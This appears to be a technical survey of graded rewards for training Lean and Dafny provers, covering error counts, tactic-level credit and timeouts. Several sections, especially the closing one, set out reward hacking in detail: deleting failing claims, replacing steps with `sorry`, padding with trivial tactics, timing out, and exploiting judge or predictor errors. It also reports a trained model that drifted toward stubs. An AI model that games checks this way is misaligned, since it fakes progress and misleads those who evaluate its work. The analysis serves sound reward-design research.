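A gated reward depends on the accuracy of its judge, so Sun and colleagues checked theirs by asking five experts to classify 100 repairs. They measured agreement with macro F1, which gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.602 against the experts' most common answer. The experts scored 0.592 when each was compared with the others, and random guessing would score about 0.25. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one expert, but experts often disagree about these categories.

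During training, the model can learn which deletions the judge misses. If the judge mistakes a deletion for a genuine fix with probability $q$, and makes no other mistakes, a deletion that compiles earns $q$ on average, which raises the threshold from zero to $q$. The same type of judge produced the genuine-fix figures in the table, so some of the rise from 49.9 to 70.8 per cent may come from repairs wrongly classified as genuine. The rise in the compile rate doesn't depend on the judge.

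### Current practice and the limits of the comparison

Published work on code generation in 2025 mostly used tests, rather than compiler errors, as the main reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. It recommends basing the reward on running the program whenever possible, and using other signals only to supplement it or to choose between programs that already work. For example, Posterior-GRPO (2025) rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program is correct. DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss (2025), which train models to fix reported problems in real software projects, also rely on tests.

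Some researchers use other rewards when tests are impractical to run. SWE-RL (2025) rewards similarity to a reference solution instead of running the project's tests. In code completion, the fragment often cannot run by itself, so researchers compare it with the original text. This describes published research, and commercial laboratories may train their models differently.

Graded rewards are safer for proofs than for programs in one respect. A model can earn the full reward for compiling by deleting the faulty part of a C++ program, but it cannot get a proof accepted by deleting a necessary step, provided that the training code keeps the theorem fixed and checks for `sorry`. At most, the deletion can raise the score of a failed proof. Lean's check of a finished proof is also stronger than a set of tests, which a program can pass by luck or, as Le and colleagues note about one benchmark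 that shows its tests to the model, by hard-coding the answers.

A program that passes 15 of 20 tests partly works, and someone other than the model chose those tests. A proof script that states the right theorem and has no errors or placeholders is a proof, so there is no equivalent of CodeRL's reward level for programs that run but fail a test. Every reward level for a failed proof has to come from error messages or some other estimate of progress.

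The closest equivalent to a passed test is an intermediate claim that Lean accepts, such as a `have` statement with a complete proof. The claim is true under the assumptions available at that point. But the prover chooses its own claims and can choose ones that are easy to prove and useless for the theorem.

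## Scoring a failed proof by the number or the kind of its errors

A count score falls as the number of error messages rises. One simple version, for an attempt with $E$ errors, is

$$R_{\text{count}} = 1 - \frac{\min(E,5)}{5}$$

A failed proof with $E$ errors can be scored as $1 - \min(E,5)/5$, so one error gives 0.8, two give 0.6, and five or more give 0. Capping the count at five keeps a single very bad attempt from widening the range of scores, but if every attempt in a group has at least five errors, they all score 0 and the grading doesn't distinguish them. Other versions divide the number of errors by the length of the script, in lines or tactics. For a script with $T$ tactics, the per-step score is $1 - \min(E,T)/T$.

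Scoring by the kind of error assigns each kind a fixed value. A plausible scale for Lean gives 0 for a parse error, 0.1 for an unknown name, 0.2 for a type mismatch, 0.3 for a failed tactic, 0.4 for unsolved goals and 1 for an accepted proof. The scale also needs a rule for attempts with several kinds of error, which here receive the lowest of the corresponding values.

Like any error count, both scores need separate checks for `sorry` and for runs that Lean did not finish.

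### Four failed proofs, scored both ways

Here is the earlier theorem about squares with a correct proof:

```lean
theorem squares (x : Nat) (h : 2 < x) :
    4 < x * x ∧ 2 * x < x * x := by
  have h1 : 4 < x * x := by nlinarith
  have h2 : 2 * x < x * x := by nlinarith
  exact And.intro h1 h2
```

Consider four ways to spoil it:

- Attempt A opens a bracket in the last line, `exact (And.intro h1 h2`, and never closes it.
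- Attempt B replaces the last line with `constructor` and two bullets, `exact h_1` and `exact h_2`, which misspell the names of the two claims.
- Attempt C uses `omega` for both claims, as in the earlier example.
- Attempt D consists of the single tactic `constructor`.

| Attempt | Errors | Count score | Per-step score | Ladder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 parse error | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | One bracket |
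| B | 2 unknown names | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.1 | Two correct spellings |
| C | 2 failed tactics | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Two suitable tactics |
| D | 1 "unsolved goals" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Proofs of both claims |

The ladder ranks the attempts in exactly the wrong order. If they formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, so training would most strongly reinforce the script that proves nothing and most strongly discourage the one that lacks a bracket. Under the count score, A and D would both have an advantage of 1, and B and C would both have an advantage of −1.

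These examples were deliberately chosen to make the ladder do badly. It would do better on a group that contained meaningless text, which produces a parse error, and a long proof with one easy goal left open at the end. The per-step score ranks all four attempts correctly, but partly because D is so short. Adding ten lines of `have : 1 = 1 := rfl` to attempt C would raise its per-step score from 0.6 to 0.87, above attempt A, without bringing the proof closer to completion.

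### Does the ladder run in the right order?

The ladder follows the order in which Lean parses the text, looks up names, checks types, runs tactics and finally checks for open goals. But in a tactic proof, Lean repeats the middle three stages for every tactic. An unknown name in the fortieth tactic can therefore come after 39 tactics that worked, while an "unsolved goals" error can come from a script with only one tactic.

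Errors with the same message can also take very different amounts of work to fix. An unknown name may be a misspelling, as in attempt B, or an invented lemma that contains the whole difficulty of the theorem. In the second case, there is no correct name to substitute, so the prover has to find the missing proof.

Measuring how often a prover repairs each kind of error is one way to test the usual ranking. The repair-trained Goedel model in *Compile to Compress* fixed "failed to synthesize" errors more than fifty times as often as `linarith` failures. "Failed to synthesize" errors arise while Lean works out the types in an expression, so the usual ranking would most naturally place them with type mismatches, below failed tactics. The result is evidence against that ranking, but it comes only from problems the original model had failed to solve, and a prover can remove an error without finishing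 the proof.

Successful repairs may also be too rare to give a reliable rate for each kind of error. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write verified Dafny programs, with up to four attempts at each task. In the logged training episodes, the first attempt failed 558 times, and a later attempt succeeded in only 14 of these. On validation tasks, a later attempt succeeded after 3 of 233 first failures. Tan does not break these successes down by kind of error, and doing so would leave only a handful in each category.

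### A small reward has full force when every attempt fails

The formula for the advantage shows why making a doubtful score small does not limit its influence in an all-failed group. Suppose attempt $i$ in such a group earns $b + \varepsilon g_i$, where $g_i$ is its error score, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive weight. Then

$$A_i = \frac{(b + \varepsilon g_i) - (b + \varepsilon\bar g)}{\varepsilon\,\text{std}(g)} = \frac{g_i - \bar g}{\text{std}(g)}$$

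Both the weight and the constant cancel. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 therefore give the best failure an advantage of 1.73, the same as a complete proof has with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it has little effect unless the spread of rewards is about as tiny.)

The weight does matter once a group contains a success. With rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the advantages are −0.66, −0.66, −0.40 and 1.72. Training now discourages the attempt that earned 0.2, though slightly less than the other failures. So the same script with the same reward can have an advantage of 1.73 or −0.40, depending on whether another attempt succeeded.

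On theorems that the prover almost never proves, nearly every update would therefore follow the error score at full strength.

Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is $r_i - \bar r$, which is 0.075 for the best failure in the first group and 0.75 for a complete proof among three attempts that earn 0. Shrinking the graded part of the reward then shrinks its influence in proportion. The change to the model may not shrink by as much, because optimisers such as Adam rescale updates by their recent size, and if almost every group fails, most of the recent updates come from these small signals.

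A drawback of not dividing by the group's standard deviation is that rare successes lose much of their extra weight. With a binary reward and the division, a lone success among 32 attempts has an advantage of about 5.6, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. Without the division, the advantages are 0.97 and 0.5, so the rare proof counts for only about twice as much.

### Where a timeout belongs

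A timeout has no natural place on a scale of errors, since Lean stopped before it could accept the proof or report what was wrong. Giving timeouts the lowest score could penalize correct proofs. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, found that most timed-out proofs in their training data were correct.

The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, collected 24,576 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter prover and gave Lean 60 seconds to check each, but it ran out of time on 870. When the team rechecked these with a limit of 600 seconds, Lean reached a verdict on 797, of which 463 (58.1 per cent) were valid proofs. Even if the 73 still unresolved were all wrong, more than half of the original timeouts were valid. Among attempts that Lean had judged within the first minute, 63.9 per cent were valid, so a timeout was a poor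 guide to whether a proof was correct.

Short limits also seem to produce a worse prover. Milikic and colleagues trained the same model for one epoch with limits of 60 and 13 seconds, then tested both versions on miniF2F with a limit of 180 seconds:

| Reward during training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8 | 72.8 | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4 | 71.3 | 1,050 |
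| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8 | 69.7 | 720 |
| Lean and predicted verdicts | 62.2 | 72.4 | 720 |

Their settings also list a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout, apparently meant to be mild. If it applies before normalisation, its effect is large in a group where no attempt succeeds. In a group of eight with seven ordinary failures and one timeout, the timeout has an advantage of −2.65, as far below zero as a lone success would be above it. The timed-out attempt may well be the only correct proof in the group, although the chance is presumably lower than 58 per cent when the other seven attempts failed to prove the theorem.

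Treating a timeout as a missing result makes more sense. Training code can check the attempt again with a longer time limit or leave it out of the group's mean. Leaving it out, however, could let a prover avoid a low reward by writing proofs that take too long to check.

### Predicting what Lean would report

Another response to slow checks, shown in the last row of the table, is to predict the missing verdicts. Milikic and colleagues trained two models on 4.84 million Lean programs. The first predicts whether a proof is valid. If it predicts success, the second copies out the program and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The pair accepts a proof only if both models do.

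During training, Lean and the predictors run at the same time. The predictors finish after about 90 seconds, when Lean has returned about 43 per cent of its verdicts. The system keeps those verdicts and uses predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by about 31 per cent and left pass@1 almost unchanged.

On 68,932 attempts by three public provers, the two-stage system predicted Lean's verdict with 87.8 per cent accuracy. The second model was much weaker at reproducing Lean's feedback on invalid proofs, with an F1 score of 0.623 compared with 0.969 on valid ones. This score compares the blocks of text the model inserted with Lean's own, and reaches 1 when every block matches exactly.

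Exact matching is stricter than ranking errors by kind would require. In one example, the model predicted "type mismatch" where Lean reported "application type mismatch", and the two would probably rank the same. But the model predicted no error for 260 of 1,002 invalid proofs. It also could not supply an error count, because its training examples stop at the first error.

A prover can also learn to exploit a predictor's mistakes. The two-stage system wrongly accepted 17.8 per cent of invalid attempts at training step 25 and 28.9 per cent at step 250. With a much smaller predictor, the share wrongly accepted rose from 87.6 to 99.6 per cent, and after one epoch the prover's pass@1 was 48.4 per cent, lower than before training. Even with the better predictor, replacing Lean for every attempt gave a pass@1 of 59.0 per cent.

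### Few provers have trained on these scores

Few published Lean provers seem to train on an error count or a ranking of Lean error types. Zhang and colleagues give every kind of failure the same penalty, and *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) rewards correct formatting but otherwise distinguishes only success from failure. Kim and Yun grade proofs by the position of the first error. AlphaVerus, a system for verified Rust programs, uses error counts to guide a search rather than as a training reward. The closest experiments come from program verification.

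Tan gave a Dafny program a reward of 0 if it did not build, 0.1 if it built but failed verification, and 1 if it passed. A separate check gave 0 to programs that weakened the specification or made Dafny skip the proof. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks raised the mean reward on held-out tasks from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

These means are not verification rates, although the thesis sometimes treats them as such. A mean of 0.581 could mean that between 53 and 58 per cent of programs verified, depending on how many of the others built. The ambiguity is more serious in Tan's second run, which used tasks chosen to exclude weak specifications. The held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The thesis reports the final figure as a pass rate of 9.7 per cent, but a model would score the same if nearly all its programs built and none passed verification.

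Tan found signs of such a drift in the first run. In the five validation tasks with logged outputs, the model settled on short templates, some of which built but failed verification. By the stub formula, if honest failures do not build, a program that is certain to build has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than a 10 per cent chance of success. The untrained model's success rate was well below that threshold. However, weak specifications explain much of the drift. One task required only a non-negative result, so returning 0 passed verification and earned the full reward.

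A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model, up to four attempts per task and further penalties for cheating and malformed output. The share of held-out attempts that built rose from about 5 to 67 per cent, while the share that passed verification rose from 1 or 2 to about 10 per cent. A program has to build before it can pass, so the gap between the two shares is not evidence of cheating. Tan did not train a model on a binary reward for comparison, so the ladder's contribution is unknown.

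### Counting obligations instead of errors

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, provide the best direct comparison between a graded and a binary reward. They trained models to write programs in Dafny and in Nagini, a verifier for Python. Ma and colleagues sort the conditions that the verifier has to prove, called proof obligations, into five categories:

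- postconditions, which must hold when a routine finishes
- preconditions, which must hold when another part of the program calls it
- safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of an array
- loop invariants, which must hold at the start and after every pass through a loop
- termination conditions, which ensure that the program eventually stops

Before an episode begins, they count the obligations $N_c$ in each category $c$. If the verifier then reports $e_c$ failures in that category, the score is

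$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

where the sums skip categories with no obligations. When the model writes the whole program, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two 0.25. A separate task supplies a correct program and asks only for the annotations that help the verifier prove it. For this task, loop invariants have the highest weight.

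Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety conditions. A program that meets only the safety conditions scores 0.33, but would score 0.5 with equal weights. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with equal weights in practice. A program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

Several other choices deal with the weaknesses of a plain error count. The totals are fixed in advance, so the model cannot improve its score by adding easy obligations. The verifier checks each obligation separately, so one failure does not hide another. A program that does not compile produces no failed obligations and would otherwise score 1, so the training code sets its score to 0. A timeout counts as a failure to verify.

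For annotation repair, the researchers also take intermediate facts from a reference proof and test whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove them. They insert each fact as a separate assertion rather than as a loop invariant, because the verifier could use an added invariant to help prove that same invariant. They drop facts that the verifier can prove without any annotations, which removes about two thirds of the facts on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs.

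The final reward adds 2 for a fully verified program. It subtracts 1 if the model changed the specification and 3 if the program assumes something it should prove. Using this reward, the binary reward and supervised training, Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench:

| Training | Annotation repair (%) | Whole program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Supervised, on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
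| Binary reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The gain of 22.5 points on whole programs is far larger than any improvement from graded rewards in the earlier code-generation work. Part of it might come from a helper model that rewrites annotations, since each run used a helper trained on its own type of reward. But the graded run reached 88.7 per cent without a helper. The 1.5-point gain on annotation repair is too small to mean much, because each figure comes from one attempt per problem, using the checkpoint that scored best on those same held-out problems.

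Ma and colleagues attribute the graded reward's advantage on whole programs to groups in which every attempt fails. This is plausible but incomplete, because the untrained model solved about two thirds of the problems in both tasks. The two rewards also differ in more than partial credit, since the binary reward gives 0 both to ordinary failures and to programs that cheat. The comparison covers only DafnyBench. Annotation repair in Nagini would have been a harder test, as the untrained model solved only 3.1 per cent of those problems. Graded training raised this to 68.8 per cent.

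The bonus of 2 makes stubs less attractive. If genuine attempts that fail do not compile, the harmless program that scores 0.33 has a higher expected score than a genuine attempt whose chance of success is below 11 per cent. Without the bonus, that threshold would be 33 per cent. In a group where every attempt fails, though, none earns the bonus, and GRPO gives the differences in $\Omega$ full weight.

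Lean has no direct equivalent of this score. A program's specification provides a list of obligations before the model writes anything, whereas a Lean theorem usually starts as a single goal, and how it is divided depends on the proof the prover writes. With only one fixed obligation, $\Omega$ is either 0 or 1, the same as the binary reward.

### Comparing a failed proof with a known one

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) also improves on a binary reward, but without counting errors. Its model, TopoVerus, repairs proofs that depend on loop invariants in Verus, which checks Rust programs. The model earns 1 if Verus accepts the result, plus smaller rewards for formatting and for resembling a reference proof. The resemblance reward is the share of the reference invariants that appear in the model's proof, multiplied by the share of dependencies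 between them that appear in the right order.

Adding this term raised the success rate on 471 problems from 53.7 to 61.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from one benchmark of 266 programs with obscured variable names, where the rate rose from 58.6 to 69.9 per cent. On the 15 HumanEval problems, the rate fell from 26.7 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one problem.

The resemblance score avoids the problems of hidden and repeated error messages, but it needs a finished proof for every training problem, and it compares text rather than meaning. It counts an invariant as a match if its set of tokens overlaps enough with the reference. Sun, Yang and Pei illustrate their method with a faulty invariant that has `high <= i` where the correct one has `high < i`. The two share nearly all their tokens, so the false invariant would probably earn the same credit as the true one.

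## Crediting each tactic up to the first error

When a failed proof gets a single score, every token in it gets the same credit, so training treats the correct steps the same as the wrong ones. Kim and Yun use Lean's messages to find the earliest tactic with an error, and they penalize the tactics before it less than the rest. They also trained the same provers with an ordinary binary reward for comparison, which most work on graded rewards does not do.

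### From error messages to credit

For each attempt, Lean provides a syntax tree of the script and a log of errors with their positions. Kim and Yun sort the tactics by where they start in the text and score each one:

| Position of the tactic | Score |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in an accepted proof | 1 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at the first error or later | −0.10 |

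Here is the theorem about squares with one unsuitable tactic:

```lean
theorem squares (x : Nat) (h : 2 < x) :
    4 < x * x ∧ 2 * x < x * x := by
  have h1 : 4 < x * x := by omega
  have h2 : 2 * x < x * x := by nlinarith
  exact And.intro h1 h2
```

The script contains five tactics, counting the two inside the inner `by` blocks. The first error is at `omega`. The first `have` therefore scores −0.05. The other four tactics score −0.10 each, although Lean finds nothing wrong with the last three. (If the training code attributes the failure to the whole `have` line, the first tactic also scores −0.10.)

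The next step subtracts the group's success rate $m$ from each score $\varphi$. The result, the tactic advantage, is added to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the first token of the tactic:

$$A = \frac{r - m}{\text{std}(r)} + (\varphi - m)$$

Here $r$ is the attempt's binary reward. All other tokens receive only the first term. Kim and Yun chose the first token because it is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, which determines the strategy and the goals that follow.

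### Which way the credit points

Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts, so the success rate is 0.25. If it accepts none, the GRPO term is zero and only the tactic advantage remains:

| Position of the tactic | Tactic advantage, 2 of 8 accepted | Total at first token, 2 of 8 accepted | Total at first token, none accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 0.75 | 2.48 | – |
| Before the first error | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
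| At the first error or later | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.10 |

The method therefore gives a signal in groups where GRPO gives none. Even in those groups the signal stays small, because the tactic advantage is never divided by a standard deviation.

But when every attempt in a group fails, every tactic has a negative advantage, including the correct ones. Training makes the prover less likely to start any of these tactics, with a penalty twice as large from the first error onwards. The lost probability goes to tactics the prover did not try, which may be better or worse.

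Even a correct step that all attempts share is slightly discouraged on average. Suppose every attempt opens with the same correct tactic and a share $m$ of the attempts succeed. If all attempts are equally long, the average tactic advantage of that opening is

$$m(1-m) + (1-m)(-0.05-m) = -0.05(1-m)$$

This is negative unless every attempt succeeds, because the method subtracts the average outcome rather than the average tactic score. The effect on an obvious opening should be small, since an update barely changes the probability of a token that the prover is already almost certain to write.

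Placing the credit on the first token creates a different problem, because the penalty can fall on the wrong token. If a prover writes `exact h_1` where the claim is called `h1`, `exact` is right and the name is wrong. But in a group where every attempt failed, `exact` receives the penalty and the misspelt name gets an advantage of zero.

### Whether padding pays

The training loss divides each attempt's total by its number of tokens. For example, a proof from a group in which every attempt failed might have four tactics of ten tokens each, with the first error in the third. Its tactic advantages add up to −0.30 over 40 tokens, or −0.0075 per token. Adding six harmless ten-token tactics at the start would change the total to −0.60 over 100 tokens, or −0.006 per token.

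Padding a failed proof with harmless tactics therefore weakens the correction it receives, and the training signal against the faulty tactic falls by more than half. However, each harmless tactic also has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely and doesn't teach the prover to pad.

In an accepted proof, by contrast, even a useless tactic receives the full 2.48 at its first token if two of eight attempts succeed. Ordinary GRPO would also reinforce useless tactics, at 1.73, because it does not distinguish them from useful ones either. The tactic advantage makes this weakness worse and also favours proofs with many short tactics.

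Padding a proof would increase its reward far more if each tactic also received credit for the tactics after it, as is common in reinforcement learning. With a score of 1 per tactic, the first tactic of an accepted ten-step proof would receive 10, compared with 5 in a five-step proof of the same theorem. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, in *Stop Summation*, identify this kind of sum as the main reason models learn to exploit step-by-step rewards. Kim and Yun tried a version that sums later rewards and found it unstable. It proved 57.5 per cent of miniF2F with 64 samples, while their main method proved 59.2 per cent.

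A prover can also reduce its penalty by timing out. An attempt that exceeds the 15-second limit receives a tactic score of 0, which is higher than −0.05. When every attempt in a group fails, training therefore discourages all of them except those that Lean cannot finish checking.

### Rewarding the correct part instead

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards the correct steps at the start of a failed solution instead of penalising them, though for mathematics in ordinary language rather than Lean. A separate model scores each step, and the first score below 0.8 marks the first error. The tokens up to that point receive 0.5 before the group's mean is subtracted. If the rewarded part makes up a third of every attempt in a group where every attempt fails, its tokens have an advantage of about 0.33 and the rest about −0.17.

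Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88 per cent had at least one correct step to preserve before the first error, and the correct part made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also took problems from a 30-question competition that their model had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and restarted the model from the correct beginnings of those attempts. It then solved eight of them. The comparison favours restarting, because each beginning received 32 continuations, or up to about 1,000 further attempts per problem. The model might have solved some of the eight with the same number of fresh attempts.

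The positive reward also taught the model to split its reasoning into many small steps, so that more text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues call this step inflation, and the negative scores in Lean avoid it. They reduced it by withholding the reward from the text just before the first error, over a length equal to that of the question. With this change, average accuracy across eight benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with GRPO for the three models they trained.

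Inflating the reward would be even easier in Lean, since steps such as `have : 1 = 1 := rfl` always pass. If each error-free tactic in a failed proof earned a positive reward, each of these steps would earn one too.

### What the experiments found

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers that write whole proofs without reasoning in ordinary language. One was STP-Lean, which had already been trained on conjectures that a model generated for itself. The other was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which they first trained on 500,000 examples from the STP dataset because its proofs were otherwise too poor for reinforcement learning. Each run used 10,000 samples from that dataset and four attempts per theorem, and took less than a day on four graphics cards.

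If a prover succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, about 66 per cent of groups of four contain no success, compared with 3 per cent of groups of 32. The small groups used here therefore give a method that learns from all-failed groups a larger advantage over GRPO than it would have with the group sizes common elsewhere.

The table gives results for STP-Lean with 64 samples per theorem, as a mean and standard deviation:

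| Training | miniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| GRPO with binary reward | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic advantage only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| **Both (main method)** | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Both, errors not carried forward | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Both, success rate not subtracted | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Both, −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
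| Both, −0.50 from the first error | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| Both, credit on all tokens of a tactic | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Both, credit on the last token | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |

On miniF2F, the main method gained 2.5 points over the starting model, while ordinary GRPO gained 1.2. The difference of 1.3 points is about three of the 244 test theorems. On ProofNet, no form of training in the table improved on the starting model. With 32 samples, however, the main method raised the ProofNet score from 17.2 to 18.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 for GRPO.

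The gains for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 were smaller on miniF2F. With 64 samples, the starting model proved 57.2 per cent of the problems, GRPO 57.4 per cent and the main method 57.8 per cent. On ProofNet, the figures were 17.7, 17.6 and 18.5 per cent.

Across both provers, both benchmarks and both sample sizes, the main method beat GRPO in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. This is encouraging, but the comparisons involve only two provers, and most of the differences are about as large as the reported spread. That spread probably comes from repeated sampling of one trained model, in which case it leaves out the variation between training runs. The abstract's claim that tactic-level supervision helps "in most settings" is a fair summary, more so than the paper's references to consistent gains.

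The main method also had or tied for the highest miniF2F score among about a dozen variants. If Kim and Yun chose it because of these results, some of its lead is due to luck.

### How much the position of the error contributed

The most informative ablation gives every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.10, regardless of where the error is. It uses only the verdict and the boundaries between tactics from Lean. It still reached 58.7 per cent on miniF2F with 64 samples, and with 32 samples it beat the main method by 57.7 per cent to 57.1. Most of the improvement over GRPO on miniF2F therefore doesn't seem to depend on the error messages.

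The extra weight on the first token of each tactic could also explain some of the improvement. Spreading the credit over all tokens or moving it to the last one lowered the miniF2F score by 1.4 to 1.7 points, more than ignoring the error's position did. The blanket penalty in groups where every attempt fails could help too, by making the prover try something else. A run with both penalties set to zero, which is not among the published settings, would have separated these explanations because it keeps the extra weight but has no signal when every attempt fails.

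On ProofNet, the position of the error may matter more. Equal penalties lowered the score by about one point, or roughly two theorems, at either sample size.

The tactic advantage also needs to be combined with the ordinary outcome term. Training with the tactic advantage alone barely changed STP-Lean's performance on miniF2F, although it matched the main method for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 at 64 samples.

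### A step without an error can still be useless

Kim and Yun describe any tactic without an error as a verified reasoning step. Lean guarantees that the original goal follows if the prover can prove the goals such a step leaves, but not that those goals are provable. In the theorem about squares, the tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`. Lean accepts this because anything follows from a contradiction, but the assumption `2 < x` is not contradictory, so the proof cannot be finished from there. Under the scoring rule, `exfalso` still counts as a step before the first error.

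Their own failure case is less extreme and probably more typical. The theorem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, characterises the functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed because the goal involved an unknown function and quantifiers. Every step before `omega` was valid, but the approach could not have proved the theorem.

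Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scores give identical credit to a useless step and an essential one before the same error. When no attempt succeeds, their formula penalises the steps before the error half as much as the failing step, although they say that the method does not penalise those earlier steps.

The same assumption underlies their theoretical motivation, which borrows from potential-based reward shaping. They assume the chance of completing a proof rises with every error-free tactic and falls to zero at the first error. But a step such as `exfalso` can reduce the real chance to zero without causing an error. Their assumption would also imply positive credit before the error, a large penalty at the error and nothing afterwards, whereas the actual scores are negative throughout. In the appendix, they claim only that the scores put the stages in the right order, not that the scores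 preserve the best policy.

Some failed proofs may have no tactic to mark as the first error, because Lean reports "unsolved goals" for a whole block rather than for one tactic. Unless the training code assigns that message to a tactic, every step scores −0.05, and a prover can avoid the harsher penalty by stopping before a risky step. Wrapping a tactic so that its failure produces no error would have a similar effect.

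### Correct work after the first error

A prover writes from left to right, so once a script contains an error, nothing the prover adds can make Lean accept it. This is the case for carrying the error forward, but the later steps aren't necessarily bad.

In the example with `omega` and `nlinarith`, the two claims are independent. Replacing `omega` completes the proof, so all three tactics after it were correct. If the prover had stated the claims in the opposite order, `nlinarith` would have come before the error and scored −0.05 instead of −0.10. The olympiad proof has to establish an equivalence, whose two directions are also separate tasks, but the failed `omega` in one direction gives the harsher score to every tactic in the other.

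After a failure in a flat block, Lean skips the remaining tactics, so they never appear in the error log. Without a rule that carries the error forward, the training code would treat them as error-free. This may explain why removing the rule lowered the miniF2F score from 59.2 to 58.2 per cent. A more precise rule could carry an error only to the end of its own block and to steps that use the failed claim, and score independent blocks separately.

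### What the training logs could reveal about gaming

Kim and Yun did not measure whether their provers learned to exploit the scores. During training they tracked the outcome reward, the tactic reward, mean response length and entropy, which measures how varied the prover's choices are. Mean length stayed stable under every method, which they take as evidence that the gains did not come from trivially longer proofs.

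That makes heavy padding unlikely, but a prover could replace substantial tactics with harmless ones at the same length. A more direct test would compare how many tactics can be deleted from accepted proofs without breaking them, before and after training. The starting model already tended to pad. Kim and Yun print one of its proofs, which ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption`, all after a step meant to close the last goal.

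## Deleting or stubbing out content to lower the count

A prover can lower its error count by correcting a mistake or by removing the text that contains it. Removing the text is usually much easier. Removal gains nothing under a binary reward, but a reward based on the error count is the same for both edits.

### One proof and its shortcuts

This theorem adds a third claim to the earlier one about squares:

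```lean
theorem powers (x : Nat) (h : 2 < x) :
    4 < x * x ∧ 2 * x < x * x ∧ 8 < x * x * x := by
  have h1 : 4 < x * x := by omega
  have h2 : 2 * x < x * x := by omega
  have h3 : 8 < x * x * x := by omega
  exact ⟨h1, h2, h3⟩
```

The three claims are true and together prove the theorem, but `omega` fails on each of them, so Lean reports three errors. Under the count score $1 - \min(E,5)/5$, the attempt earns 0.4. None of the following edits brings it closer to a proof:

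| Edit | Messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 `omega` failures | 0.4 |
| Delete the last line | 3 `omega` failures, 1 "unsolved goals" | 0.2 |
| Delete or comment out every line after the statement | 1 "unsolved goals" | 0.8 |
| Cut the script off before the final `⟩` | 1 parse error | 0.8 |
| Replace each `omega` with `sorry` | 1 warning | 1.0 |
| Replace the whole proof with `sorry` | 1 warning | 1.0 |

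Deleting only the last line lowers the score, because the three failures remain and nothing closes the theorem. Deleting each claim after that removes one error, and the score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A whole-proof prover can avoid the low-scoring step by sampling a very short script directly. Deleting a claim but keeping the last line doesn't raise the score, because Lean then reports an unknown identifier in the last line instead of the `omega` failure.

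Commenting out a line removes the same error messages as deleting it, but the text stays in the file. A reward that divides the number of errors by the number of lines may therefore still count the commented line.

Cutting a proof off in the middle of an expression causes a parse error, which hides most of the other errors. This can happen by accident when an attempt reaches its length limit. Unless the training code discards unfinished attempts, a truncated proof can score twice as high as the same proof written to the end.

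Replacing the failing steps with `sorry` removes every error. Lean prints one warning for the theorem whether it contains one `sorry` or three, so even counting warnings would not distinguish a full outline from an empty one. If the reward depends only on errors, both score as high as an accepted proof.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose the training code does check for `sorry`, and honest failures earn 0.4 as in the example. An empty proof always earns 0.8. By the stub formula, it has a higher expected score than any honest attempt with less than a two-thirds chance of success.

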